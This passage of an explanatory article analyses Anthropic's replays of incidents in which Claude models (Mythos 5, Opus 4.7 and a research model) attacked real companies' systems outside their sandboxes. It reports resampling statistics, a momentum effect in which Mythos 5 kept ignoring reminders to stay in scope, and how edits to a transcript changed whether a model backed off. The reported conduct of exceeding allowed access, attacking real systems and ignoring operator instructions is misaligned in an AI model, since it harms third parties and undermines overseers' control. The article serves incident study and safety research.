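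The absolute rates may overstate how often the behavior would occur in real use. Anthropic points out that the auditor was trying to cause harmful behavior and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in deployment. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 percent, it accepted the infrastructure as real but treated the people or companies it met as bots or actors. A model that attacks a system it correctly treats as simulated might hold back in a real one, although Mythos 5 did not hold back during the original incident.

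### Restarting a run from the middle

The replication started every run from the beginning. Anthropic also resampled from points inside the original runs. To do this, an investigator cuts a transcript after some step, gives the model everything before the cut, and lets it continue many times. The text before the cut is the context x, and the share of continuations that misbehave estimates p(x). The investigator can also edit one detail of the transcript and see whether that share changes.

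Other researchers have used this method on models' written reasoning. To find out how much a sentence matters, *Thought Anchors* (2025) generates 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, then compares the final answers. In the second set, the model often writes much the same sentence again, so the main measure uses only the continuations from that set in which the new sentence has a different meaning.

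Resampling changed the interpretation of the research model's incident. In July, Anthropic noted that this model, its newest, was the only one to stop after recognizing a real target. It said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but called for more testing. In September, it repeatedly restarted the run from the point where the model recognized the company and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of these continuations, so it had stopped by luck in the original run and would usually have continued the attack.

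Small edits to the same point in the transcript had a large effect.

| What the researchers changed | Continuations that backed off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral text added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the environment is simulated added to the reasoning | 0% |
| Statement that the situation is real added to the reasoning | 100% |

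Once the reasoning contained a plain statement about whether the target was real, the outcome no longer varied. Most of the randomness at this point therefore seems to come from what the model writes about its situation. However, the researchers inserted these statements, and a conclusion the model reaches on its own may be less decisive.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on a different feature, whether it was told that access was prohibited. When Anthropic replayed part of its attack, the model engaged with the real company's site in 69 percent of continuations. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67 percent), since the model had already identified the company as real. A banner on the site saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site and changed nothing. A firm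 prohibition from the operator cut the figure to zero.

Mythos 5 often acknowledged evidence that the target might be real but carried on. Just before it committed to publishing the package, signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of continuations.

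Anthropic also replayed key decision points with other models, sampling one turn each time. The table gives the approximate share that went ahead.

| Decision point | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 77% | 0% | 15% |
| Research model turns to neighboring systems | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 25% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 83% | about half | 18% |

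All three models from the incidents would usually have gone ahead again. Among the newer models, Opus 5 has a ρ of about 0.67 in an equal mix of the three points, because it always stops at one point and almost never at another, whereas Mythos 5.1 has a ρ of only about 0.01, so chance accounts for nearly all of its variation.

Three contexts are too few to characterize a model, though. When Mythos 5.1 was restarted from the point where the research model had originally stopped, it backed off within ten turns in only 14 percent of continuations. Counting this as a fourth context raises Mythos 5.1's ρ to almost 0.4, even though this test allowed more turns than the others.

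The 77 percent for Mythos 5 in the table and the 45 percent of continuations that acted outside the sandbox come from the same point in the same transcript. The 77 percent is how often the model went ahead on the next turn, and the 45 percent is how often it took particular actions over five turns. Language models graded the outcomes in both tests, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. It trusts comparisons between versions of a replay more than absolute rates.

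In replays longer than one turn, another Claude model made up the tool results, which may have differed from those the real systems would have returned. The replays also cover only three incidents, and for Opus 4.7 they concentrate on the most aggressive of its four runs. A more basic limitation is that every continuation starts after steps the original model had already taken, which a newer model might never have taken.

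### How early chance becomes later context

A chance event early in a run becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so how much of a failure counts as chance depends on where the investigator splits the transcript into context and continuation.

Suppose an agent loses its assigned target and finds an unfamiliar server. In step one it decides who owns the server, and with probability 0.1 it wrongly concludes that the server belongs to the exercise. In step two it either attacks the server or leaves it alone. It attacks with probability 0.91 after the wrong conclusion and 0.01 after the right one. Seen from the start of the run, the probability of an attack is

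0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1.

| Where the run is cut | Rate of attack, p(x) | Within-context variance | Between-context variance | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step one | 0.1 in every run | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the steps | 0.91 in a tenth of runs, 0.01 in the rest | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.81 |
| After step two | 1 in a tenth of runs, 0 in the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |

In any run, the same agent looks like the constant-rate model at the start and like the all-or-nothing model at the end. The possible rates after a step must average out to the rate before it, so a step can spread the rates apart but can't bring them closer together. If investigators draw runs at random and cut them all at the same stage, ρ can rise as the cut moves later but can't fall. ρ therefore depends on where they cut the runs, much as it depends on whether testers count each wording of a request as a separate context.

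Where to separate per-context from per-sample variance depends on what the copies share. If an operator starts 100 copies of this agent from the beginning, about ten will attack, and rarely more than 20. If the operator instead starts all 100 from one state saved between the two steps, there is a 10 percent chance that the state contains the wrong conclusion and about 91 attack, and a 90 percent chance that it doesn't and only about one does. About 91 will also attack if a lead agent draws the wrong conclusion and hands it to 100 others. A retry from just after the wrong conclusion fails 91 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a retry from the beginning.

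Incident investigators work backwards from a failure, so they usually start from a point where the model has already gone wrong. In this example, 91 percent of attacks follow the wrong conclusion, so an investigator who restarts from just before an attack would probably find an attack rate of 91 percent, while one who reruns the whole task would find 10 percent. Anthropic's replays are of the first kind, so they show that the attacks were likely once the models had reached certain points in their runs, but not how likely the models were to reach those points.

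Anthropic started one set of replays from an earlier decision point, where the research model had spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real. In 75 percent of these replays, the model concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was likely but not certain. After reaching that conclusion in the original run, the model interpreted most of what it found as part of the simulation.

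Mythos 5's interpretation of the evidence also depended heavily on the earlier transcript. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without that transcript, to separate instances of Mythos 5 with the same weights. These instances judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions.

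Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88 percent of answers acknowledged a possible effect. By action 250, about 15 percent did. The figure was close to zero after the first compaction, which replaced the earlier transcript with a shorter version, and rose to about 40 percent after the second. According to Anthropic, more samples at the same points would have added little precision because answers drawn after the same action were highly correlated.

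An instruction also became less effective as the model continued to act after receiving it. Near the points where Mythos 5 had done harm, Anthropic inserted a message reminding it to touch only the systems named in its task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed, 45 percent after two turns, and 40 percent after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

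The experiment shows how ignoring an instruction once, by chance, can make the next violation more likely. It does not show how the model would behave if it received the reminder three turns earlier in a live run. The intervening turns presumably came from the original transcript, which had no reminder. If so, the edited transcript shows a model that has already ignored the instruction three times. In a live run, most copies of the model would have stopped at once and never reached that context.

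The point from which a run was restarted also mattered when the model had permission to quit. Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model always quit within four turns when restarted from where it found that its target was down, but it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time when restarted from where it was considering whether its environment was real.

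Some chance events in a model's reasoning have little effect on the outcome. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the same idea often reappears later. It defines an idea's resilience as the number of removals needed to keep it from returning. In an example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a strong enough model evaluating a logical expression gets the right answer from whichever step it restarts. If an agent is as persistent in attacking a server, changing one early thought will not prevent the attack, because the agent will find another reason for it. The attack rate is then nearly the same after every version of that thought, and an early cut already gives a high ρ across tasks.

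### Would the research model have stopped later?

If the research model had not stopped when it did, it might have stopped soon afterwards or never, and Anthropic says it does not know which is more likely. Even a low chance of stopping at each decision makes an eventual stop likely if the decisions are fairly independent, but if they are strongly correlated, the attack could continue indefinitely.

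To calculate the size of the difference, we can treat each block of ten actions as one decision with an average 5.5 percent chance of stopping. In the partly correlated case below, each run has its own fixed chance of stopping, drawn from a beta distribution, and the correlation between two decisions in the same run is 0.5.

| Decisions in the same run | Still attacking after 10 actions | After 100 actions | After 500 actions |
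|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.5% | 57% | 6% |
| Partly correlated (0.5) | 94.5% | 85% | 78% |
| Fully correlated | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

If decisions were independent, half of the attacks would end within about 120 actions. An operator could expect most of them to stop without intervention, though possibly after a lot of damage. If decisions were fully correlated, only an outside monitor or a change in the context could end a run that continued past the first decision.

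The momentum effect suggests correlation, since each additional turn of attack made Mythos 5 less likely to obey the reminder. But new evidence can interrupt the pattern, as it did when the research model saw the name of a real company. Mythos 5 continued for more than 1,800 actions after deciding to publish its package, but one such run is not enough to settle the question. A run that stops early enough never becomes an incident, so the recorded incidents overrepresent runs that kept going.

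Longer replays could show whether decisions to stop are independent or correlated. An investigator would let the continuations run for several hundred actions and measure the share of remaining attacks that stopped in each block of ten actions. If decisions are independent, that share should stay near 5.5 percent as long as the evidence in front of the model stays similar. If they are correlated, the share should fall, because the runs most likely to stop would drop out first.

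Outside investigators would need access to the models to do this. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, says investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce its behavior in similar situations, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had not published its findings on the Claude incidents by early December 2026.
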